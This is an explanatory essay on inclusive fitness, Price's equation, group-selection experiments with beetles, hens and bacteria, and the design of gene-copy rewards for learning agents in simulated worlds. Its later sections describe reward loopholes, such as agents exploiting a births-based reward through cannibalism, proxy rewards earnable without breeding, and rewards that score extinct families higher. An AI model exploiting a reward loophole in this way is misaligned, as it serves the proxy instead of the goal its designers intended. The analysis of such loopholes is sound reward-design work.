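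Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reject the new measure. They say that it doesn't predict the direction of selection by itself, and that it has seemed to succeed only where two errors cancelled out. They also think Fromhage and Jennions misread Hamilton. In their view, he removed only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average. In a species where every breeder has a helper, help is part of the average, so the breeder should keep credit for its young. Hamilton wrote of removing "all components which can be considered as due to the individual's social environment", which fits Fromhage and Jennions' stricter reading better, but Wild and West's reading makes better sense of the breeder and helper.

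### What the new count repairs

With inclusive fitness as the score, a sterile worker can earn credit, and an animal that harms its sister's young loses credit. The older questions about timing remain. Hamilton counted adult offspring in a model where each animal breeds once, and Fromhage and Jennions note that, strictly, each offspring should be weighted by its reproductive value. Different genes can still require different totals. In Grafen's example, a man with a son and a daughter has two offspring when we count for most of his chromosomes, but one for his X chromosome, one for his Y, and none for his mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers.

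The hardest requirement is knowing what each animal caused. A field biologist has to estimate how many young a sister would have reared without help, but the designer of an artificial world can rerun the same day with the help removed. Chance events would make a single rerun unreliable, so each act would need many reruns. When two animals can succeed only together, removing either one would leave no young, so each gets full credit for all of them. That is acceptable for training, because each animal learns how much its own choice contributed. But an experimenter who added up the scores to decide which family to breed from would count the same young twice.

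## Whose reproduction counts when members of a group die for it?

When a honeybee worker stings a mammal raiding the hive, her sting tears out of her body and she dies, usually without having had any young. A skin cell badly damaged by sunlight also kills itself, through a process called apoptosis. Like the bee, the cell scores zero if we count only its own offspring. But deaths like these help the colony send out swarms and the body have children.

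Inclusive fitness credits the worker with the young she causes her relatives to have. The alternative is to measure the colony's fitness instead of the worker's. This seems natural for a body, since we don't measure the fitness of a rabbit's skin cells separately. It is harder to justify when group members can also breed for themselves, because they then compete with one another while their group competes with other groups.

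### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose 200 asexual animals live in two groups of 100. Some are altruists, which have fewer offspring because they help their whole group, and the rest are selfish. If p is the share of altruists in a group, each selfish member leaves 10 + 5p young and each altruist leaves one fewer. The first group has 80 altruists and the second has 20.

| | Group with 80 altruists | Group with 20 altruists | Both groups together |
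|---|---|---|---|
| Young per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Young per selfish member | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists' share after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Altruists become less common within each group but more common overall. The last column shows why. Most altruists live in the group where everyone does well, so the average altruist leaves more young than the average selfish animal, even though it leaves fewer than its selfish neighbours. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

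George Price published a general equation for such changes in 1970, and Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, derives it in a few steps. Give every animal a trait value z, here 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish animal. Let w be its relative fitness, meaning its number of young divided by the population average, which is 12 in this example. If young have the same trait as their parent, the average trait in the next generation is the average of w × z, because each parent counts in proportion to its young. The average of w is always 1, so the change in the average trait is

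Δz = average(w × z) − average(w) × average(z).

The right-hand side is the covariance of w and z, written Cov(w, z), which is positive when animals with a high z tend to have a high w. (The full equation has a second term for young that differ from their parents, for example through mutation. It is zero here.)

In 1972 Price split the covariance into two parts. With W and Z for a group's average fitness and average trait, and groups of equal size,

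Δz = average of Cov(w, z) within each group + Cov(W, Z) between groups.

Within a group, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in relative fitness between altruists and selfish members. That difference is −1/12 and p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both groups, so the within-group part is −0.16/12, or about −1.3 percentage points. Members of the first group average 13.2 young and members of the second 10.8, so W is 1.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Each group's W differs from the average by 0.1 and its Z by 0.3 in the same direction, so the between-group part is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or +3 points. The sum is +1.7 points, as in the table.

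The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are spread. If the groups had 60 and 40 altruists instead of 80 and 20, the within-group part would be −2 points and the between-group part only +0.3, so altruists would fall from 50 to 48.3 per cent.

Even the 80–20 split helps altruists only for a while if the two groups stay apart. If nothing limits the groups' growth, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 59 per cent in the eighth generation, as the first group outgrows the second. It then falls towards zero, because selfish members keep increasing their share of both groups. Mixing everyone after one generation and drawing new groups of 100 at random doesn't help either, because the new groups are nearly alike. The altruists' share then drops from 51.7 to about 49.7 per cent, below where it started. Altruism of this kind lasts only if groups keep re-forming with uneven shares of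 altruists, for example because each group descends from a few founders.

### Wynne-Edwards and his critics

Biologists argued about groups for years before they had this equation. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding, or drive out group members, to keep the local population in balance with its food. Groups that bred without limit would strip their land and starve, and restrained groups would take over the land. The idea spread beyond zoology. According to *The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023), the anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that warfare and male supremacy were a form of population control that had evolved culturally for the good of the group.

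The difficulty is that when a restrained breeder leaves food, other restrained breeders have to share it with the young of unrestrained neighbours, which are more numerous.

George Williams added another objection in 1966, that a benefit to the group may be only the sum of benefits to its members. If every deer in a herd runs fast to save itself, the herd is fast, but the deer's speed did not evolve for the herd's sake. Apparent restraint can also serve the individual, since a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could gives up no surviving offspring if a larger brood would starve.

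In 1964 John Maynard Smith asked what it would take for real restraint to evolve. In his model, a single fertilised female mouse colonises each haystack. Her descendants breed there for several generations until the haystacks are cleared. All the mice then scatter, mate at random and colonise new haystacks. Haystacks with only restrained mice produce more mice than the others. But Maynard Smith assumed that in any haystack with both restrained and selfish mice, the selfish ones completely replace the restrained ones before the mice leave. Restraint can then survive only through haystacks where every mouse is restrained, and these are rare when the allele for restraint is rare.

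The result depends heavily on the assumption of complete replacement. In the example above, the altruists in the better group lose only 1.2 points in a generation, so many altruists would still leave a mixed group that broke up early. David Sloan Wilson, the best-known defender of group selection, later made this objection to the haystack model.

Tooby calls the rejection of ideas like Wynne-Edwards's "the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin", but Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, think the field is in theoretical disarray, partly because biologists are reluctant to revisit the rejection of group selection in the 1960s. Critics of group selection seem right about Wynne-Edwards, who never explained why selfish breeders wouldn't take over a group from within. But that only means that the within-group part of Price's equation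 probably outweighs the between-group part for restrained breeding. The between-group part could still be larger for other traits, or in populations with a different structure.

### Two scores for a group

Group fitness can mean either the average number of young a group's members have or the number of new groups the group founds, and a designer who wants to score groups has to choose between them. Krupp, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, calls these collective fitness 1 and collective fitness 2. The worked example used only the first, since neither group founded another.

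Counting new members and counting new groups can rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose one honeybee colony raises 30,000 workers in a summer and never swarms, while another raises 15,000 and sends out two swarms that start new colonies. The first colony does twice as well if we count new bees, but only the second has reproduced as a colony. The difference is starker in a body, where a tumour adds cells but reduces the chance of having children.

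### Breeding whole groups

In the 1970s, Michael Wade tried selecting directly among populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He started each population with 16 adults in flour and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he took the founders of the next populations from the largest populations, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment every population founded one successor, whatever its size, so the only selection was among beetles within a population.

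The treatments diverged within three or four rounds, and at times their population sizes differed from the controls' by more than 200 per cent. The controls changed too, shrinking from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds. Wade attributed this decline to selection within populations, which can favour habits that benefit an individual beetle but make its population smaller.

When Wade selected for small populations, cannibalism increased in some of them. In others, the beetles developed more slowly than the controls or laid fewer eggs. People often retell the experiment as a joke at Wynne-Edwards's expense, in which Wade got beetles that ate one another's young instead of restrained breeders, but laying fewer eggs is at least close to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind. A population could also get a low score just by developing slowly, because larvae that hadn't matured by day 37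 didn't count as adults.

William Muir's experiment with hens had a more useful aim. Crowded laying hens peck one another, often fatally, and egg producers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns and kept all the daughters of one father together in a cage. He then selected or rejected each family as a whole. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports these changes:

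| In cages holding several hens | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, 348 days would have given about 181 eggs, so survival alone accounts for about 90 of the 146 extra eggs. By the sixth generation, the caged groups had about the same death rate as unselected hens living alone, 9.1 per cent of which died in a year.

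Those unselected hens lived alone, so comparing the second generation with the sixth can't rule out that conditions in the shared cages had also improved. *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) reports a later comparison that helps with this problem. About 20 per cent of a gentle line developed by Muir and Heng-wei Cheng died in communal cages, significantly less than in a control line or a commercial one.

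Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, which found that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment. But in such experiments a person decides which groups reproduce, so the results don't show how often differences between wild groups are large enough to matter.

Biologists can watch the second kind of group fitness evolve in bacteria. In an unshaken tube of broth, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* soon uses up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants that produce a sticky polymer form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the polymer slows a cell's growth, so cells that stop making it multiply faster inside the mat. When there are too many of these cheats, the mat sinks.

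Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and colleagues published an experiment in 2014 in which mats had to found new mats. Under one regime, the experimenters purged the cheats, and glue-making cells founded the next mat. Under the other, a mat could reproduce only through its cheats, which in effect served as its eggs. A mat had six days to grow and produce some cheats, which spent three days as free-living cells and then had to give rise to new glue-makers. If a mat failed at either stage, its line died out and the descendants of another mat took its place.

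After about ten of these life cycles, mats under the second regime had begun to evolve a switch between the two kinds of cell. Their success at founding new mats was also no longer linked to the growth of the cells within them, which didn't happen under the regime that purged cheats. A designer who scored each mat by its number of cells would have missed the improvement. In later work by the same researchers, cells from different mats competed during the free-living stage, which favoured fast-growing cells and harmed the mats.

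### Are kin selection and group selection the same thing?

Each of Muir's cages held hens with the same father, so cage-mates were at least half-sisters. His programme can therefore be seen as kin selection as well as group selection. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a companion study of the birds' behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) describe the line as selected on "kin's group performance information", a phrase that covers both.

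The worked example can also be read either way. The altruist shares of its two groups are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance among all 200 animals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.36, which is the relatedness r between an animal and its whole group, itself included. Each altruist gives up one offspring, so c = 1, and adds 0.05 offspring to each of the group's 100 members, so b = 5. Hamilton's rule, rb > c, holds because 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is greater than 1. Multiplying the difference of 0.8 by 0.25/12 gives a rise of 1.7 points, the same as the two parts of Price's equation gave. With the 60–40 split, r is 0.04 and the rule correctly predicts a decline.

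Some of the disagreement is about what "altruism" means. Suppose the animals form groups of four at random, so that r is a quarter and rb is 1.25. The altruists spread, but each one gives up one offspring and gets back 1.25, a quarter of the benefit it provides. It therefore has more young than if it had done nothing, though fewer than the selfish members of its own group. By Hamilton's standard this is self-interest, while many group selectionists would call it altruism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* notes that biologists typically use "altruistic" for any trait with a cost to the individual, even a small one that doesn't reduce its fitness overall.

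Krupp accepts that the two accounts always agree on how far a trait has changed, but denies that this makes them equivalent as explanations. Price's equation can register selection between groups even when group membership has no effect on reproduction. For example, suppose fast runners leave 12 young and slow runners leave 10, whoever they live with, and one group has 80 fast runners and the other 20. The equation attributes 36 per cent of the increase in fast running to selection between groups, although every animal would have had just as many young living alone.

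A method called contextual analysis corrects this. It first accounts for each animal's own trait, then tests whether the make-up of its group also affects its fitness. For the runners, group make-up has no further effect, so the between-group part is zero. For the altruists, the within-group part changes from −1.3 to −2.1 points and the between-group part from +3 to +3.8, so the total stays the same.

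Contextual analysis has its own problem, which Okasha showed by treating an organism as a group of alleles. Suppose all organisms leave the same number of young, but one allele benefits from meiotic drive, as the t haplotype does. That allele's success depends on which allele it is paired with, so the method indicates selection between organisms even though they all reproduce equally.

Krupp concludes that no statistical formula can identify the level of selection, meaning the kind of unit whose differences in success drive the change, and that biologists need to know what causes what. That seems right, and the designer of an artificial world can check the cause simply by shuffling the animals into different groups and running the same generation again. Fast running will spread by exactly the same amount, but altruism will spread or decline depending on the new groups, because with altruism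 the grouping affects who has young.

### Free riders, policing and cancer

Muir scored whole cages because breeding from the best individual layers can lower the output of the flock. He told The Western Producer that a hen may lay more because she fights for a bigger share of the food.

Scoring the group removes that incentive for the breeder, but members that contribute nothing still share in the group's success. Suppose an experimenter always breeds from the group that started with 80 altruists, because it has the higher total. That group also started with 20 selfish members, whose descendants each leave one more offspring per generation than the altruists do. After 18 generations, altruists are in the minority. Selecting among many groups would slow this or reverse it if some groups happened to have fewer free riders than others.

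Members of real groups often limit free riding by policing one another. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker would spread her alleles best through her own sons, since each of her alleles has a 50 per cent chance of being in her own son and only a 25 per cent chance of being in a son of the queen. For another worker's son, the chance depends on how many males the queen mated with. If ten males fathered equal shares of the workers, it is 15 per cent. A worker therefore spreads more of her alleles by laying eggs and also by eating other workers' eggs, which leaves more room for the queen's sons. Workers do eat most of these eggs, and in colonies with a queen only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. If the queen had mated with only one male, the chance for another worker's son would be 37.5 per cent, and a worker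 who ate his egg to make room for a brother would spread fewer of her alleles.

Bodies have a simpler protection, because nearly all animals begin as a single cell. Using the numbers from the worked example, a group founded by one animal that clones itself contains only altruists, who have 14 young each, or only selfish animals, who have 10. Selfish animals therefore have no altruists in their group to exploit, and the within-group part of Price's equation is zero. A skin cell that kills itself loses nothing in the long run if its death protects the eggs or sperm, which carry copies of the same genes.

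Mutations bring the variation back. A cell with a mutation that keeps it dividing when it should stop, or alive when it should die, leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and further mutations can help those descendants outgrow other cells. This is how cancer develops, and a cancer cell counted as an individual has high fitness. Selection between bodies works against cancer, because animals that die of it before breeding leave no young. This selection has presumably shaped the genes that stop damaged cells from dividing and the immune cells that kill abnormal ones. It has much less effect on cancers that appear after an animal has finished breeding.

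Most cancers die with the body they grew in, so their cells would have no descendants if we counted after a long enough time. But a few survive, including a dog tumour that spreads when living cancer cells pass between animals during mating. It has outlived the dog it arose in by thousands of years. However long we waited to count descendants, those cells would score higher than the skin cell that killed itself, unless the designer had decided in advance to count dogs rather than cells.

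Counting new groups would exclude the tumour, but the designer must then define a group. If a honeybee colony splits into ten swarms that are all too small to survive the winter, a designer who counts in autumn will record ten new colonies, though all of them will be dead by spring.

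## What happened when fitness was written as a reward for learning agents?

A designer who counts alleles, whichever bodies carry them, doesn't have to choose between counting cells, animals and groups. Two teams have written rewards for learning agents this way. João Abrantes, Arnaldo Abrantes and Frans Oliehoek, in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small worlds with births and deaths. Andries Rosseau, Raphaël Avalos and Ann Nowé, in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested a similar reward in simple games and proposed three more for a richer world.

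### A reward for every living copy

The 2020 reward starts from a kinship function. If agents i and j each carry N genes,

k(i, j) = (number of places where i and j have the same allele) / N.

At each time step, a living agent receives a reward equal to the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself. An agent with two living clones and one relative that shares half its alleles receives 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. A newborn that dies after one step adds to the reward for only that step, so an agent earns little by producing young that soon die.

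If the reward stopped at death, an agent would have no reason to die for its family. At its last step it therefore also receives a final reward for the copies that outlive it:

K_0 + γK_1 + γ²K_2 + …,

where K_0 is its summed kinship with the agents alive just after its death, K_1 the same sum one step later, and γ the discount factor. Suppose an agent has ten clones, and an attacker will kill either the agent or two of the clones. Nine family members remain if the agent saves itself, and ten if it dies. If numbers then stay constant and γ is 0.9, the discounted total is 90 if it lives and 100 if it dies.

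Nobody knows the later K's when the agent dies. The program could calculate them by running the world forward, but with at most 100 agents and γ at 0.9, it would need 88 steps to get within 0.1 of the right answer. Each agent's neural network already estimates the total reward the agent can expect, so Abrantes and colleagues instead averaged the surviving relatives' estimates, weighted by kinship. This substitute is sensible for clones, since a surviving clone earns reward for exactly the same copies.

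### From survival to self-sacrifice

In the simpler of the two worlds, agents reproduce without sex and have a single gene, so kinship is 1 within a family and 0 between families. Five founders with different alleles start on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent eats one unit of food per step and dies when it runs out of food or passes the age of 50. Between the ages of 5 and 40, an agent with more than 20 units of food produces a clone and gives it 10 units. An agent can also attack a neighbour. Two hits kill the neighbour, and the killer gets half of its food.

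There are no mutations. Each family has its own neural network, which learns from the reward. The allele has no effect on behaviour and is only a label that determines whose survival counts.

The researchers divide training into four eras. In the first, agents learned to stay alive and to attack the strangers they met. In the second, they gathered enough food to breed, but relatives then met more often, and killing within families rose to its highest level. In the third, agents learned to recognise and spare their kin, and average lifespan peaked. In the fourth, old, infertile agents began to let younger relatives eat them, and lifespans fell but the population grew.

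The main graph of these eras uses a substitute, the "sugary reward", which multiplies each agent's kinship by the food it has just collected. It gives faster feedback than the reward for living copies, because a family that forages badly takes a while to starve. But it is a proxy, since a family could earn it by collecting food without ever breeding. The same eras appeared with the reward for living copies, so the self-sacrifice doesn't seem to depend on the substitute. The eras were less smooth, though, because some families fell behind and later caught up. In one simulation this twice caused upheavals, which the researchers named the First and Second Family Wars.

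### The same act as in PolyWorld

Under the world's rules, being eaten can benefit an agent's family. An agent that has just become infertile has about ten steps left to live. If it holds 20 units of food, a relative that kills it gets half, and those 10 units are what a parent gives a newborn. The family loses at most about ten steps of one member's life and gains enough food for a newborn that may live for 50 steps and breed. Apart from the gift at birth, killing is the only way food passes from one agent to another, so cannibalism works as a form of inheritance.

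To test whether cannibalism helped, the researchers blocked attacks between members of one family and compared its size over 90 test episodes. The family ended up smaller with attacks blocked, whereas before the fourth era it had ended up larger. Agents had long been killing relatives, but this only became useful once the young were eating the old.

PolyWorld's cannibals also ate their relatives, but births there added free energy, and a reward for the number of births would have encouraged this waste. In the 2020 world, a parent that gives a newborn 10 units of energy and eats it at once gets back only 5, so it can't gain energy by producing young for food. Cannibalism exploits a loophole if the reward counts births, but serves the objective if the reward counts living gene copies. A designer who wanted peaceful agents would still have to make peacefulness part of the reward.

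### An evolutionary rival

Abrantes and colleagues compared their method, which uses a gene-copy reward, with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. CMA-ES generates many random variations of a network, scores them, and shifts later variations towards those that scored well. The score was a family's size, at first summed over time and later measured at the end of 500 steps. Both methods trained small networks on 20 processors. The agents trained on the gene-copy reward had larger populations, longer lives and more births than those trained with CMA-ES.

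The CMA-ES families formed a line and swept diagonally across the map. An emptied tile takes 20 steps to refill, and the sweep let them step only on full tiles. This works well for a family alone in the world. But when the researchers put the two best families from each method in one world, the CMA-ES families consistently and quickly went extinct.

This is good evidence that agents can learn from the gene-copy reward, but weak evidence that learning beats evolution. The researchers acknowledge that CMA-ES wasn't designed for worlds where the competitors are improving too. It is also only one of many evolutionary algorithms.

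### Adding sex

In the second world, each agent has 32 genes, and two fertile neighbours produce a child with a random half of its genes from each. There are no separate sexes. One network controls every agent, because there are too many genotypes to train one for each. With training, the founders' genes survived better, and agents seemed to find mates by going to one part of the map when they became fertile. This experiment used the food-based substitute, so it doesn't directly test the reward for living copies.

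Rosseau and colleagues doubt that these results clearly show social behaviour beyond ordinary teams. The formulas also have problems that neither paper discusses. They measure kinship as raw genetic similarity, with no correction for alleles that unrelated agents share. This does no harm at first, because the five founders share no alleles. But without mutation, alleles disappear by chance until every agent has the same genome, and rewarding an agent for copies of its genes then means rewarding it for the size of the whole population.

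The shortcut for the final reward is also less accurate for partial relatives. Suppose a dead agent shared a quarter of its alleles with each of eight identical survivors. Its correct reward is 8 × 0.25 = 2 per step, but each survivor's estimate is 8 per step, so the average of their estimates is four times too high. The reward also favours inbreeding. Because genes in this world don't affect the body, inbred young would be as healthy as any others.

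### Prisoner's dilemmas between relatives

The 2025 paper uses the same similarity measure, written h, but applies it to payoffs. An agent's inclusive reward is its own payoff plus h times the payoff of each other agent it plays. The test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. With b = 3, c = 1 and two players that share three of their four genes, the rewards are:

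| The agent | Its partner | Agent's own payoff | Inclusive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2.25 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 1.25 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever its partner does, but one given the inclusive reward always does better by cooperating.

In the first experiment, Rosseau and colleagues made 64 agents, one for every possible genotype with six genes and two alleles per gene. Each agent could tell its partners apart but couldn't see their genes, and learned separately how to treat each one. Agents began to cooperate at the similarity where hb exceeds c, as Hamilton's rule predicts if h is relatedness. Without the inclusive reward, all the agents defected.

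The match with Hamilton's rule is less impressive than it sounds, because any learning procedure that works at all should find the threshold. Cooperating changes an agent's inclusive reward by hb − c whatever the partner does, and the agents considered only the current round. The experiment can't test whether h is the right measure, because none of the agents reproduce.

Raw similarity, the fraction h of genes two agents share, probably isn't the right measure, because it includes chance matches between strangers. Correcting for these gives a relatedness of 2h − 1. Suppose an agent that cooperates loses 0.4 times as much as the recipient gains. Using raw similarity, it should cooperate with anyone who shares at least three of its six genes, which is 42 of the 64 agents, including itself. Using the corrected measure, it should require five shared genes, which leaves only seven agents. If these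 agents did reproduce, an allele that made its carriers help the 35 agents excluded by the correction would be selected against.

### Relatives as neighbours

In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell their partners apart, so each had to treat everyone alike. The researchers made eight groups of eight clones and varied how often links connected different groups, keeping the average number of partners at nine. This setup imitates limited dispersal, where animals stay near their birthplace and so mostly meet relatives. Agents cooperated more when fewer links connected different groups and when b was larger relative to c. Some agents cooperated even without the inclusive reward.

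Chance similarity matters here too. The following thresholds aren't in the paper, but they follow from its three-gene genotypes and the way it links the agents:

| | All links equally likely | Links between groups a tenth as likely as links within them |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to partners | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Cooperation raises the inclusive reward if b/c exceeds | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Relatedness after correction | −0.02 | 0.49 |
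| Hamilton's rule favours cooperation if b/c exceeds | never | 2.0 |

When all links are equally likely, partners are no more related than random members of the population. Helping them still increases the inclusive reward once the partner gains about twice what the helper loses.

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of staying near relatives in agents that received no reward. Each agent inherited a mutated copy of its single parent's network and never learned, so a habit could spread only if its carriers left more descendants. An agent could give food to a neighbour, which did nothing for the feeder's own survival or breeding. Feeding still evolved. Agents fed others more, and directed the feeding more at their own young, in worlds where being fed made a bigger difference to an infant's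 lifespan.

The researchers then removed each possible aid to kin selection separately. Hiding which infants were an agent's own weakened the pattern, but putting newborns in random places weakened it much more. This result supports the limited-dispersal idea better than the games do, because the agents' behaviour affected which networks survived.

### Three proposed rewards

Rosseau and colleagues planned to move next to Neural MMO, a game world where agents gather food and water and fight. A world like this has no payoff table, so they proposed three ways to calculate fitness:

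- The longevity reward is the summed similarity to every distinct genotype alive, including the agent's own.
- The replication reward is the similarity to each newborn, minus the similarity to each agent that dies.
- The combined reward is the summed similarity to every living agent.

They hadn't tested any of them, and the paper doesn't work through cases like the ones below.

The longevity reward has the most obvious loophole. It is meant to preserve a genotype, but it rewards mutants far more than exact copies. Suppose genotypes have ten genes. An original and nine different variants, each with one gene changed, give the original a reward of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 per step, while ten exact copies give it only 1. An agent could eat a clone of itself without losing any reward, provided another copy survived. Extra copies do protect against losing the genotype altogether, but if the original type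 died out and the variants survived, the reward would fall only from 9.1 to 8.1.

One fix is to reward the agent for the fraction of its alleles that still have at least one living carrier. Ten exact copies and the mixed family would then both receive a reward of 1.

The replication reward is +1 per birth and −1 per death, weighted by similarity, so it has the same discounting problem. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, γ was 0. If it were also 0 here, later deaths would have no effect on an agent's decision to breed.

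The combined reward has the same weakness, although it looks safer. If counting continues after the agent dies, the earlier algebra for births and deaths applies, and the two rewards rank all behaviours in the same order. If rewards stop when the agent dies, the rankings can differ. A parent with the replication reward then avoids the penalty for any young that die after it does, while a parent with the combined reward has a strong incentive to stay alive, even at its family's expense.

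Rosseau and colleagues say the combined reward corresponds to the 2020 reward. The reward per step is the same, but their formula has no separate final reward for copies that outlive the agent.

### Counting twice, and dying out

A sum over relatives counts the same animals repeatedly when it is used to measure fitness. In a family of ten clones, each receives 10 per step, for a total of 100. In a family of 20, each receives 20, for a total of 400. An experimenter who chose families by their total reward would therefore give a family twice the size four times the credit.

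The incentive for a single agent can still be right. If it keeps one more clone alive for a step, its reward rises by 1, as it would for one more step of its own life. The other clones' rewards rise too, but that doesn't change which of its choices is better. But the reward is noisy, because in a family of 300, saving one relative makes the reward 300 instead of 299, while births and deaths elsewhere may change it by more.

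A more serious problem is that a family that dies out can score higher than one that survives, although Abrantes and colleagues describe their reward as always aligned with fitness. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a family of clones that stays at 10 members forever has a discounted total of 100, while one that has 20 members for ten steps and then goes extinct has about 130. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the order, with totals of 1,000 and about 191. But if the larger family lasts 100 steps before going extinct, it wins again with about 1,268. For any discount factor below 1, the extinct family scores higher if its boom lasts long enough.

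The same paper suggests a different reward for future work, the logarithm of the ratio of this step's reward to the last step's. Like the geometric mean, this would favour steady growth over gambles, though extinction would score minus infinity. Discounting would also need care, because at γ = 0.9 a family that doubled and then halved ten steps later would gain 0.69 and lose only 0.24, even though it ended at its original size.

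### Larger worlds

The Neural MMO plan dates back to at least May 2022, when Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé presented it at a workshop, with the same games and the same three rewards, in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. No one appears to have published a test of a gene-copy reward in a world as rich as Neural MMO. Researchers have built large worlds with births and deaths, but they used simpler rewards or none.

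Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020), in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, gave predators and prey 4 points for each birth. Predators also earned 1 point per catch, and prey lost 1 when caught. A prey animal that bred once and was then eaten still gained 3 points overall, and its score didn't depend on what happened to its young. Leaving the fate of the young out of the score may have done little harm in this ecosystem, since they needed no care.

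The Computational Model Library's *PredPreyGrass* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents are rewarded only for reproducing. The project page *Rewards in PredPreyGrass MARL* reports that predators learned to chase and prey to flee without any reward for eating or surviving. Another, *Rewards scaling in PredPreyGrass MARL*, reports that populations died out when a birth earned 1 point and lasted when it earned 10. Multiplying every reward by ten can't change which behaviour earns the most, so the agents with the smaller reward presumably failed to learn how to earn it. The page doesn't report how many training runs this comparison is based on.

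Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, sees a similar difficulty with giving a large reward for each surviving offspring. An animal must do many unrewarded things, perhaps several times each, before receiving the reward, and is unlikely to do them all by chance. Bailey's agents instead inherit rewards for more immediate things, adjust them through experience, and pass on the adjusted versions. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, also let agents inherit rewards, but changed the rewards by mutation.

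The largest of these worlds has no reward. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 60,000 agents at once on a grid of over a million cells. A parent that has collected enough resources can make a mutated copy of itself, but must supply the copy's biomass from its own. The total biomass in the world never changes. Long trips for food and attacks on other agents evolved without a reward, and some behaviours appeared only in the larger worlds. The researchers had to decide how much biomass a parent gives up for a child, but they didn't need a formula for how much the child is worth to its parent.

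## Why do animals have drives for food and sex instead of a drive for descendants?

Animals don't seem to learn from a reward that measures fitness itself. They find food, warmth and sex rewarding and pain and thirst unpleasant, but acting on these feelings leads to descendants only in the right conditions. If a designer had settled every question of definition and could calculate exactly how much each act adds to an animal's fitness, that number would seem the obvious reward to use instead.

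Part of the reason is that an animal's brain has to produce its own reward, whereas the program supplied it in the worlds of Abrantes and colleagues. Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that an animal's reward signals always arise inside its body, for example in the dopamine system. The brain can therefore base these signals only on what it can sense or work out while the animal is alive.

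### Why fitness is hard to learn from

An action's effect on fitness appears long after the action. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn may store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. By then it has done thousands of other things, and it can't tell from the birth which of them helped. Many of its descendants will be born after its death, when it can no longer learn anything. Abrantes and colleagues avoided this problem because each family shared one network, which kept learning after a member died.

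Births are also rare. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a successful birth. If a better diet raised this to 3 per cent, detecting the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 3,800 encounters on each diet, which would produce about 190 births in total. A reward for certain nutrients avoids this wait by giving the animal feedback at every meal.

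Animals can't perceive some of their fitness, even when it isn't delayed. For example, a male langur can't see which infants carry his genes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explains that learning is in general impossible when an agent can't perceive its reward, because two different reward functions may fit everything it will ever observe. An animal can avoid this problem with a built-in assumption, such as that any chick in its nest is its own. But that replaces fitness with a proxy, which cuckoos exploit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

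Finally, a brain can't reward something it has no way to represent. To value grandchildren, it would need to track who descended from whom. *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Acting on such a concept would require storing even more information. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a couple of dozen pages can describe basic grammar, while our still rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. A taste for fat requires none of this knowledge. If animals that like fat a little more leave more young, the taste spreads, however complicated the reasons fat helps them.

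### What a built-in taste adds

Samuelson and Swinkels proved, in a simple model, that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world does best by valuing only descendants. If the agent misjudges its chances of having descendants, it will generally do better if it also values certain acts for their own sake.

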